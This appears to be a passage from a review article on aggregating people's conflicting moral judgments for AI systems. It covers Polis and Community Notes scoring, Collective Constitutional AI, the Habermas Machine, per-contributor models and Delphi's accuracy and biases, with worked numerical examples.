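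They compared these rules on choices about kidney patients, charitable food deliveries, language-model responses and Moral Machine dilemmas. For the language-model data, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people. Some of these people were worse off under averaging, pooled training and random dictatorship than with a coin toss. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of people.

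On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features should count in an option's favour but differed in how strongly they felt. On language-model responses and Moral Machine dilemmas, they also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against an option. Random dictatorship still lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in all four datasets, because none of them resembled the case where one person has an enormous stake. When the researchers assumed that people's choices contained almost no random error, random dictatorship also spread welfare most evenly.

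These gains and losses are estimates from the fitted weights, and nobody asked the contributors how they felt about the models' decisions. If a person objects to an option because of something the researchers did not record, the estimates omit that loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that whoever sets the weights and minimums has considerable power, and that pooled training already sets such weights through the choice of contributors.

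### The defence of averaging

Defenders of averaging can object that proportional influence is a demanding standard. In the 90-degree example, the minority wins 37% of disputes under averaging but would win none if each case were decided by majority vote. This is because a vote counts only how many people are on each side, whereas averaging can accept a small loss on one feature in exchange for a large gain on another. The minority gets no such advantage from averaging if the groups are exact opposites, but then no decision can satisfy both.

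Defenders of averaging can appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite in support of adding up utilities. If society's preferences obey the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. When preferences are linear, this amounts to taking a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Someone who rejects every such average must reject one of the theorem's conditions, for example because they think fairness matters in addition to individual welfare.

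The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get or how to compare one person's utility with another's. A project that keeps the fitted lengths of people's vectors treats predictable answers as a sign of strong preferences. But people can also answer unpredictably because a case is close or they lack a clear strategy, as the studies of repeated kidney choices showed. Making all vectors the same length avoids favouring predictable people, but it discards any real difference in how much people care.

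More data of the same kind may not resolve this. Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons generally cannot show which option produces more total welfare, because populations with different strengths of preference can produce the same win rates. An even split between two options could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases. Under some assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. A project could then choose an option that better protects those who would lose most.

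## What can be done when there is no single consensus?

Averaging produces one model even when people's preferences conflict. A project can instead search for positions that opposing groups both accept, or keep the disagreement in the model and decide separately how to act on it.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source web tool, first developed in 2012, for finding common ground among large numbers of people. It influenced rules on ride-sharing in Taiwan. According to *The Consensus Algorithm*, officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it in 2025 for a 25-year city plan. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

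1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Few people see every statement, so the software fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. Principal components analysis turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. People with few votes would bunch in the middle, because their rows consist mostly of averages. The software therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person p voted on.
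3. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. The software picks the number that separates the groups most clearly.
4. Each statement gets a group-informed consensus score, which is a product over the groups:

score = ∏ (agreements in the group + 1) / (votes in the group + 2)

Each fraction estimates the probability that a random member of the group agrees. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate ½ if nobody in the group has voted.

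Suppose that group A has 80 members, group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 78 | 2 | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Statement Y | 52 | 14 | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

Group-informed consensus can rank a statement that every group backs above one with more total support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group can block a statement that everyone else supports.

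A group can block a statement only if some of its members have voted on it. If nobody in B had voted on X, B's fraction would be ½ and X would score 0.48, ahead of Y. Polis reduces this risk by showing new statements more often.

A minority also has to form its own group on the map. If the clustering splits people along some other line, the minority's votes end up in several groups and it cannot block anything. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

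In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) applied Polis's method to ballots from 2007 on which 2,836 French voters had marked which of 12 presidential candidates they approved of. The centrist François Bayrou came eleventh, though 47% of the voters approved of him. The winner, Arlette Laguiller, had fewer supporters, but they disagreed with each other less than Bayrou's did.

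Blair and colleagues propose scores that do not rely on a single division into groups. One of them, pairwise disagreement, is proportional to

(share of people who approve)² × (average disagreement among those who approve)

where the disagreement between two people is the share of statements on which their votes differ. Bayrou comes first on this score.

They also tested what happens when votes are missing. Once more than half of the votes were hidden, Polis's ranking moved noticeably away from the ranking based on all of them, while the new scores changed little. Polis conversations in a public archive typically contain only about 15% of the possible votes, so this could be a serious problem in practice, though the test was harder for Polis than a real conversation with the same share of votes missing. Blair and colleagues' version also drops people with fewer than seven votes. If they kept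 that step here, hiding 85% of the votes on 12 candidates at random would leave about two of the 2,836 voters. Real conversations have many more statements, so a participant can miss most of them and still cast seven votes.

Multiplying approval rates is a choice about fairness. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people approve of each of two statements. Ignoring the added 1 and 2, the first statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group approve of it. The second scores 0.43 if 30 people from each group approve of it, which is everyone in the small group but less than half of the large one. Multiplication therefore ranks the second statement higher. Remesh, a similar platform, would rank the first higher because it uses the lowest approval rate in any group.

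### Community Notes

The social network X lets users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Blair and colleagues describe how its Community Notes system infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and publishes only notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. In its basic form, the model is

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

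Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the direction in which note n leans. The product fᵤ × fₙ is the support a note gets because it suits the rater's side. The term iₙ is the note's remaining support after the model subtracts viewpoint and generosity, and it determines whether the note appears. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column.

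Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest −1. The majority rates note A at 0.9 and the minority rates it at 0.1. Both rate note B at 0.7. Note A has the higher average, 0.74, but the model fits its ratings as 0.3 + 0.2 ± 0.4, where the ±0.4 comes from the raters' viewpoints, so its iₙ is only 0.2. Note B ranks higher because its iₙ is 0.4.

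With moral judgments, iₙ would be the approval an act receives beyond what people's viewpoints predict. The method doesn't require sorting people into clusters, but it corrects only for the divisions it has found. If each person's viewpoint is a single number on a left-right scale, the method doesn't protect a religious minority whose members are spread across both sides.

### Choosing principles for a language model

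Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides a language model's choice between possible responses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written its own constitution, and the researchers wanted to know what the public would write.

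The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had read about or discussed generative AI. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they also had 95. The lowest accepted score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees, or about 72% of one and all of the other. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

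*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The larger group could not have passed a principle alone, so the objection applies only to dissenters within each group. A view shared by a tenth of each group could not have blocked a principle.

When statements conflicted, the filter could drop both. One proposed statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution doesn't address which should come first. Huang and colleagues also didn't rank the principles that passed. They included principles for being as helpful to the user as possible and for being the least likely to cause harm, and left such trade-offs to the model.

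To measure the effects, they trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which only the public constitution mentions. Some of the improvement could come from caution, because the test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, and the model with the public constitution also refused more often to give opinions on political questions.

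Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, although the paper's abstract calls the models equivalent there too. The difference was just statistically significant but small, since 22 points mean that raters would prefer that model about 53% of the time.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. Huang and colleagues give some suggestive examples. In one, the public model declined to write a very scary story about death, in line with a principle to choose the "least scary" response, while the other model began a story about a girl alone at night.

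### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, drafts new statements, whereas Polis can only select from those people have written. Nasipuri and colleagues tested their scoring rule on the Habermas Machine's statements. Group members first write down their opinions. One language model then drafts candidate group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs, picks a winner. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

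*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiment's 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements. That is a modest lead, but the machine would be much cheaper to use with thousands of groups.

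*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after the mediation. Although the system was trained to win endorsement, it did not simply side with the majority. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after criticism gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because people who disliked a draft had more to say about it.

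Two people can endorse a statement that mentions each side's concerns and still disagree about what to do in the next case. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites Volpe's objection that a system optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On this view, people should be free to reason together without anyone steering them towards agreement.

Later work has tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This saves time, but a person who never reads the discussion cannot be persuaded by it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* adds that some groups may be much less willing to accept any AI mediation.

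*Habermolt* also describes research from 2025 on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. If the set has five statements, a group that shares a view and makes up a fifth of the participants could claim one of them. Such a set describes a divided population better than a single compromise, but its statements may contradict each other.

### Do these filters favour bland statements?

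A common objection to such filters, which the arithmetic supports, is that they reward statements almost nobody would reject and drop those that matter. If 95% of each of two groups agree that an AI should be good, that statement scores about 0.90, while a real compromise accepted by 75% of one group and 70% of the other scores about 0.53.

Several principles in the public constitution give a model almost no guidance, such as those telling it to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" response or the "most acceptable" one. Others are specific, such as the one about resisting users who try to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The principle about scary responses seems to have changed what the model did.

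The results also depend on what people are discussing. Blair and colleagues examined a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. The top statement under Polis's score was a worry that customers would go out less as prices rose, while the top statement under another of their scores was that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. Neither statement is bland, and people who discuss a particular policy probably write more specific statements than people who list virtues for a chatbot. The Habermas Machine's high ratings for informativeness are also evidence against the objection.

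The evidence that filters drop contested statements is stronger. Huang and colleagues started their conversation with 21 statements of their own and marked eight as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final constitution, compared with ten of the other 13. The missing statements include those on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice and support for democracy. Some of these may also have lacked a majority, in which case an ordinary vote would have removed them too.

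Huang and colleagues take the low polarisation of the votes as a sign of common ground on how AI should behave. For a typical statement, the gap between the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. But high agreement can result from broadly worded statements as easily as from shared views. Two participants who both want an AI to be "fair and impartial" may have opposite ideas of what is fair.

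Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes, with moderators or a language model rating how substantial each statement is. This could make the results less bland, but it gives more power to whoever does the rating. Reweighting also cannot produce agreement on a question that divides people, so there a project has to keep the disagreement or choose a side.

### A component for each contributor

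A model can preserve disagreement by learning how each contributor answers. Two methods described earlier work with groups. NUTMEG estimates a label for each group, and cultural consensus theory can allow several cultures. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) models each contributor individually.

The study used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained people had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, they marked whether the tweet expressed its positive side (a virtue), its negative side (a vice) or neither. Most tweets were labelled by only three or four people. The labels record which values people saw in a tweet, not whether they thought anyone had acted wrongly.

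Ren and colleagues' models share one part and have a separate component for each contributor. The shared part is BERT, an older language model, which turns tweet i into a list of numbers hᵢ. In the simpler version, the scores for the three possible labels are

scores for contributor j = W hᵢ + b + Bⱼ

W and b are the same for everyone. Bⱼ contains three numbers, one for each label, that raise or lower contributor j's tendency to choose that label. Suppose W and b give a tweet scores of 0 for virtue, 1 for vice and 1.5 for neither, which correspond to probabilities of about 12%, 33% and 55%. If contributor j has a bias of +1 towards vice, the probabilities become about 8%, 57% and 35%, so the model predicts "vice" for that person and "neither" for someone without a bias.

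In the more flexible version, each contributor has their own weights on 256 features of the tweet, so two people can differ over which tweets express a vice as well as over how often they see one. Ren and colleagues compared both versions with a BERT model that gives everyone the same prediction. The figures are F1 scores for predicting individual people's labels:

| | Same prediction for everyone | Three numbers per person | Separate weights per person |
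|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average of all five | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

The improvement was larger for purity, authority and loyalty, on which contributors agreed least. Random clicking could not have produced it.

The components may not capture moral outlooks. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with simple counts of how often each person used each label, the model did about as well. The simpler version may have learned mainly who was strict and who was cautious. The version with separate weights must have learned more than that, but the extra could include differences in training or in how people understood the instructions. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no information about the contributors' politics or values.

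They also tried to recover a consensus label from the models. For each tweet, they ran all 23 components, averaged the probabilities and chose the most likely label. With three numbers per person, this matched the consensus labels about as well as a BERT model trained directly on those labels. The model with separate weights, which was the best at predicting individuals, did substantially worse.

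Ren and colleagues blame noise, since most components had to judge tweets unlike any that their contributor had seen. Another possible reason is that the consensus label came from the few people who had labelled the tweet, whereas the average covered all 23 components. Even if every component predicted its contributor's judgment perfectly, the other 19 or 20 could have outvoted those of the people who labelled the tweet. Averaging only the components of the people who had labelled each tweet would help separate the two explanations.

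### Clusters and juries

Modeling each contributor separately requires many answers from every person. *Beyond Majority Voting* reduces this requirement by training on clusters of people who tend to agree. It measures agreement between each pair of contributors, usually with Cohen's kappa, treats 1 − kappa as the distance between them, and forms clusters with k-means. Each cluster gets its own majority label for each item, and a single language model learns to predict all the clusters' labels.

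The number of clusters is usually the smallest number of people who judged any item, so it depends on how the project collected the data. If that minimum is three, the method usually makes three clusters, regardless of how many different views people hold.

The researchers tried this on 40 datasets about sentiment, emotion and hate speech, none of which contained moral verdicts. In most of them, the same few people had labelled every item, so each person counted as a cluster. On the sentiment datasets, a model with a separate output for each cluster had an average F1 of 54.1, compared with 42.7 for a model trained on majority labels.

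That difference is weak evidence about the value of keeping disagreement. On four of the 12 sentiment datasets, the majority-vote model scored almost the same as if it had always given the most common label. In Nigerian Pidgin, for example, 55% of the texts were negative. Answering "negative" every time gives an average F1 of about 24 over the three labels, and the model scored 23.5, so it had apparently failed to learn. On the other eight datasets, the majority-vote model averaged 52.6 and the cluster model 47.9.

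The method also reduces the clusters to a single prediction by taking a majority vote among them, and the researchers scored that prediction against majority labels. This vote can override a majority of contributors. The 11 contributors in Nigerian Pidgin formed clusters of three, three and five. If all of them judged an item, four people, two in each of the small clusters, could outvote the other seven.

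*Beyond Majority Voting* also describes an earlier method, jury learning, in which the user explicitly chooses whose answers count. A model learns to predict each contributor's answers from the item and from details about the contributor, such as gender, race, politics and religion. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, for instance six religious and six non-religious people. The system then picks contributors who match, predicts their answers to a new item and combines those predictions.

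Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 probability that a religious contributor would call an act wrong, and a 0.3 probability that a non-religious one would. A jury with six of each averages 0.55, so the verdict is "wrong". With four religious and eight non-religious jurors, the average is 0.47 and the verdict is "acceptable".

This openness is the method's main strength, because anyone who disputes the verdict can see whose views counted. But a user can try different juries until one gives the desired answer. The method also relies on contributors to describe themselves truthfully, which many Mechanical Turk workers said they did not always do. And the jurors' judgments are only predictions, since nobody has asked the real people about the new case.

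### Acting on a split

A system that keeps everyone's views in its model still needs a way to choose what to do. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. In this sense, even a model with a component for every contributor aggregates their preferences once it acts.

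Suppose 60% of people consider an act wrong and 40% consider it acceptable. Besides following the majority, a system has four options:

| Option | What the system does | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalise | Gives each user the verdict that fits their own views | Most users get an answer they accept | Ignores other people whom the act affects |
| Randomise | Says "wrong" with a probability of 60% | Minorities prevail in proportion to their size | Treats identical cases differently |
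| Abstain | Gives no verdict | Does not impose a disputed view | Something still happens by default |
| Report the split | Says that 60% consider it wrong and 40% do not | Shows the disagreement | Somebody else has to decide |

Personalising suits choices that mainly concern the user, such as which jokes to filter out. It can't settle which of two patients gets a kidney when only one is available. It is also a poor way to give moral advice, because a person who asks whether an act would wrong a friend is told only what they probably already think. A personalised system also needs data on the user's views. Ren and colleagues' models, for example, have a component for each of their 23 contributors and none for anyone else.

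Randomising, as random dictatorship does, has drawbacks in individual cases. Suppose 60% of people favour one verdict and 40% favour the other. If the system follows the majority, 60% agree with the outcome. If it randomises, the expected share is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A system that randomises also cannot justify its verdict by anything about the case, which would be hard to accept for someone who was punished when another person was not.

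Abstaining works best where a person can take over or where doing nothing is safe. Community Notes abstains when a note lacks support across viewpoints, and the post then stands without a correction. A driverless car in an unavoidable accident can't abstain, because staying on course also has consequences. A project that abstains must also decide how much disagreement is too much. If it requires five contributors to be unanimous, it will usually give no verdict on an act that a fifth of people judge differently from the rest.

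Reporting the split keeps the most information and makes the fewest decisions for others. It suits a system that advises a committee better than one that must act within a second. But the percentages describe a particular sample and may be wrong for new cases, and readers may mistake 60% for a verdict. A contributor-level model can predict how all its contributors would split, but Ren and colleagues' most flexible model had weak consensus results, which is a reason to check such predictions against real answers first.

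A system could combine these options by personalising where only the user is affected, reporting the split where a person will decide, and abstaining where the default is harmless. If it has to act on other people's behalf, it still needs a vote, an average or a lottery. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the people affected should have a say in such choices, including whether to build the system at all. Those people would probably disagree as well, so combining their answers would require another aggregation rule.

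## What does a model trained on pooled moral judgments learn?

Many projects pool everyone's judgments in one training set, without keeping contributors' views apart or openly choosing between them. A language model trained on this set learns whatever predicts the answers and can then judge cases that no contributor has seen. Its verdicts may reflect a real pattern in people's moral views, but also the wording of the cases or the way researchers collected the answers. The most detailed evidence comes from Delphi, which answers short descriptions with verdicts such as "it's rude".

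### Delphi's training data

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations and rules of thumb about them |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts that may express prejudice |
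| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with clear-cut answers |

Delphi's 1.7 million examples came from a smaller number of human judgments, because the researchers used templates to turn one judgment into several examples. For instance, they paired the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others with a statement that it is rude to do so, and taught Delphi to accept the first and reject the second. They also turned descriptions into questions and varied the grammar and punctuation.

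The contributors were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) add that the Reddit forum behind Scruples supplied a substantial part of Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, which together make up about 97% of the Norm Bank. This narrow group of crowdworkers was therefore often judging situations that the forum's users, also a narrow group, had chosen to write about.

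Delphi started as a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that had already been trained on common-sense questions. Training on the Norm Bank took about three more days. Delphi classifies a description as positive, neutral or negative and gives a short verdict in words. For a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it predicts whether "general society" agrees, although the people who supplied the answers were a small and unusual part of society.

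### Accuracy on unseen cases

Delphi scored 92.8% on examples held out from training. Jiang and colleagues describe this as the share of contributors' labels that Delphi matched. But according to their methods section, three crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's written verdict on each of 1,000 examples was plausible, and the majority decided. This is an easier test on divisive items, where the same person might accept both "it's okay" and "it's rude" as plausible. Still, they report a similar accuracy of 93.2% for the full training set.

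Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,700 examples. Using a thousand times as much data cut the error rate only by about half, from 13.1% to 6.8%. One explanation is that the model had already learned similar moral views from the text it learned language from. Another is that many items are easy because a word such as "stealing" almost determines the verdict.

For a harder test, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. When the context made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. Delphi accepted speaking loudly in a library when the library was on fire, but called it rude when the speaker had lied to others about a fire. It also gave different verdicts on killing a bear to save a child and killing a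 bear to please a child. Those verdicts would be hard to produce by only adding up pleasant and unpleasant words, since "save" and "please" are both pleasant.

Training on the Norm Bank also appears to carry over to other tasks. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 examples of each of five kinds of ethical question, such as those about justice or duties. They gave the same examples to T5 and its common-sense version, neither of which had been trained on the Norm Bank. Delphi was more accurate on all five kinds, by between 2.5% and 100.9% in relative terms. Delphi must therefore have learned more from the Norm Bank than the format of its questions.

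The comparisons with GPT models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the held-out examples, or 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without worked examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training gives language models only a limited moral sense. But a few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, so part of the gap probably arose because prompts without examples didn't show what kind of answer the Norm Bank's contributors gave.

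### Recent models

Newer models predict common moral judgments well without training on a special moral dataset. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that language models predicted social norms in the United States more accurately than nearly all individual participants. This doesn't make the models better judges of right and wrong, because a person with an unusual but well-founded view would score badly on the same test.

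In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which all now have successors. The models judged 500 items selected from ETHICS, and three people judged each item. The models matched the majority human verdict on 88–89% of items, about as often as any two of the people agreed with each other (88%).

These scores may depend on how far the case descriptions had already picked out the morally important details. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and members of the public which features of a case mattered morally, how much and why. Other people then compared the responses in pairs. On 12 cases from published research, every model did as well as the public or better. On 12 new cases, which mixed the important details with irrelevant ones, three of the six models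 did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores imply that people would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's account of what mattered to the human one about 53% of the time for the published cases, but only 41% for the new ones.

The models may have seen the published cases during training. The new cases were both unfamiliar and more cluttered, so either or both could have caused the drop. Kilov and colleagues also picked the best of several human responses for each case, which made the human responses better than average. But they did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models' advantage disappeared.

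### Human rights and wording

Jiang and colleagues measured prejudice in Delphi by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right, and counted any answer to the contrary as an error.

Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The error rate was 6.1% for socioeconomic groups such as poor, homeless and wealthy people, and 1.8% for people from particular countries, with North Korea and Iran among the worst affected. Delphi made no errors on statements about gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 statements.

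Jiang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that Delphi has learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. The first wording is ambiguous, because someone who says that people in North Korea do not have a right to free speech may be reporting how the government treats them. Some of the statements were plainly factual, such as that members of a group "are held in slavery and servitude". The 1.3% therefore mixes prejudice with claims about the world, in unknown proportions. The errors that remain under "should have", mostly about groups such as homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to excuse.

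The errors also depend on which examples the model has seen. The team took 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three people check each answer. Training Delphi on the corrected answers as well reduced the error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. To find out whether the original errors accurately reflected the contributors' prejudices or came from the model's own faulty generalisation, researchers would have to ask the contributors to judge the same statements.

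Small changes to the wording of a description can also affect the verdict too much or too little. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, tested Delphi with different sums for Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated $15 reasonable and both $15,000 and $15 million okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. An early version also classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as immoral, apparently because of that word rather than the act.

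The potato example disappeared in a later version, and visitors who hunt for silly answers find more of them than ordinary users would. But other models have the same problem. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed language models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing anything morally important. Those models had scored above human level on ethics datasets.

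### Other cultures

Delphi's answers about other cultures are sometimes wrong. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues attribute such mistakes to its American training data.

The difficulty persists in more capable models. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations each. The models made societies look more alike than they are and got some of the differences wrong. A model can therefore predict American norms better than most Americans and still overestimate how much other societies share them.

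### Descriptions that sound like verdicts

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral judgments from text at all, and argue that models that do so are unsafe however accurate they become.

One of their complaints is that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is health advice. It also generated advice against drinking coffee for both Mormons and pregnant women, though the reasons are quite different. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, citing research that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. This is a fair defence of including judgments about rudeness, but not of including advice about allergies.

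A second objection is that averaging suits only some questions. When people guessed the weight of an ox in a famous contest, the mean guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality in the same way. An average of moral judgments tends to reflect the status quo. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn that discrimination is acceptable. Slavery also once had wide support, and it took open disagreement to change people's minds. People can't argue with a model that gives the prevailing answer, and they can't ask the crowdworkers whose answers shaped it to defend its verdict, because none of them gave that verdict.

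Talat and colleagues themselves note that a model of this kind learns a probability for each answer, so at best it reproduces the spread of opinion in the population that supplied the data. The averaging they object to happens later, when the program prints only the most likely answer and leaves out the minority view. A different output could keep that view, but it could not add the views of people the researchers never asked.

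Their third objection is that Delphi presents a description as a prescription. It tells the user how to act by saying "It's wrong", when it could report that most of its contributors would call the act wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the Delphi team's earlier paper, says that the aim is "only to develop a descriptive model" and that prescriptive conclusions would need further arguments. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues add that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They accept that contributors share prejudices, so they also experimented with adding explicit moral rules.

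The disclaimers are clear, but two parts of the 2025 paper go beyond description. The researchers acted on Delphi's verdicts by using them to steer another program towards more considerate stories. They also counted Delphi's denial of human rights as a failure without checking whether its contributors would have denied them too. A purely descriptive model ought to reproduce its contributors' prejudices, so calling the denial a failure relies on a moral standard from outside the data, though one most people would accept.

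Jiang and colleagues cite Talat's paper as an example of the view that morality is too personal for machines to learn. They answer that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems. If so, a model has something general to learn. But Talat's main argument would apply even if everyone agreed, because a unanimous view can still be unjust.

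### The effect of a forced choice

An accurate record of people's answers can still misrepresent their views if the question left out the answer they wanted to give. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group a driverless car should kill. Bigman and Gray tested the effect of this format on 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. Half had to choose between two kinds of victim, and the others could also say that the car should treat both equally. When the choice was between women and men, 87.7% of the first group saved women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

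Bigman and Gray then asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the accident, such as how many people would die, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the third option sounded more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. It could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study.

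The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from nine sliders that visitors could set after their 13 dilemmas. Each slider showed how much a factor should count, with the midpoint meaning that it should not count. The responses of the 585,531 people who adjusted at least one slider confirmed four strong preferences: for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint, in line with the weak preferences in the original results. The exception was social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to the midpoint. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

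The sliders are a useful check, but each one started at the preference the software had estimated from the visitor's responses to the dilemmas. This may have drawn the final answers towards the original result. The visitors were also the same self-selected group.

A later study makes the third option more concrete. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat equally" doesn't tell a car what to do. They replaced it with one of three rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The results can be set beside those of Bigman and Gray:

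| Third option | Participants | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| A specific impartial rule | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

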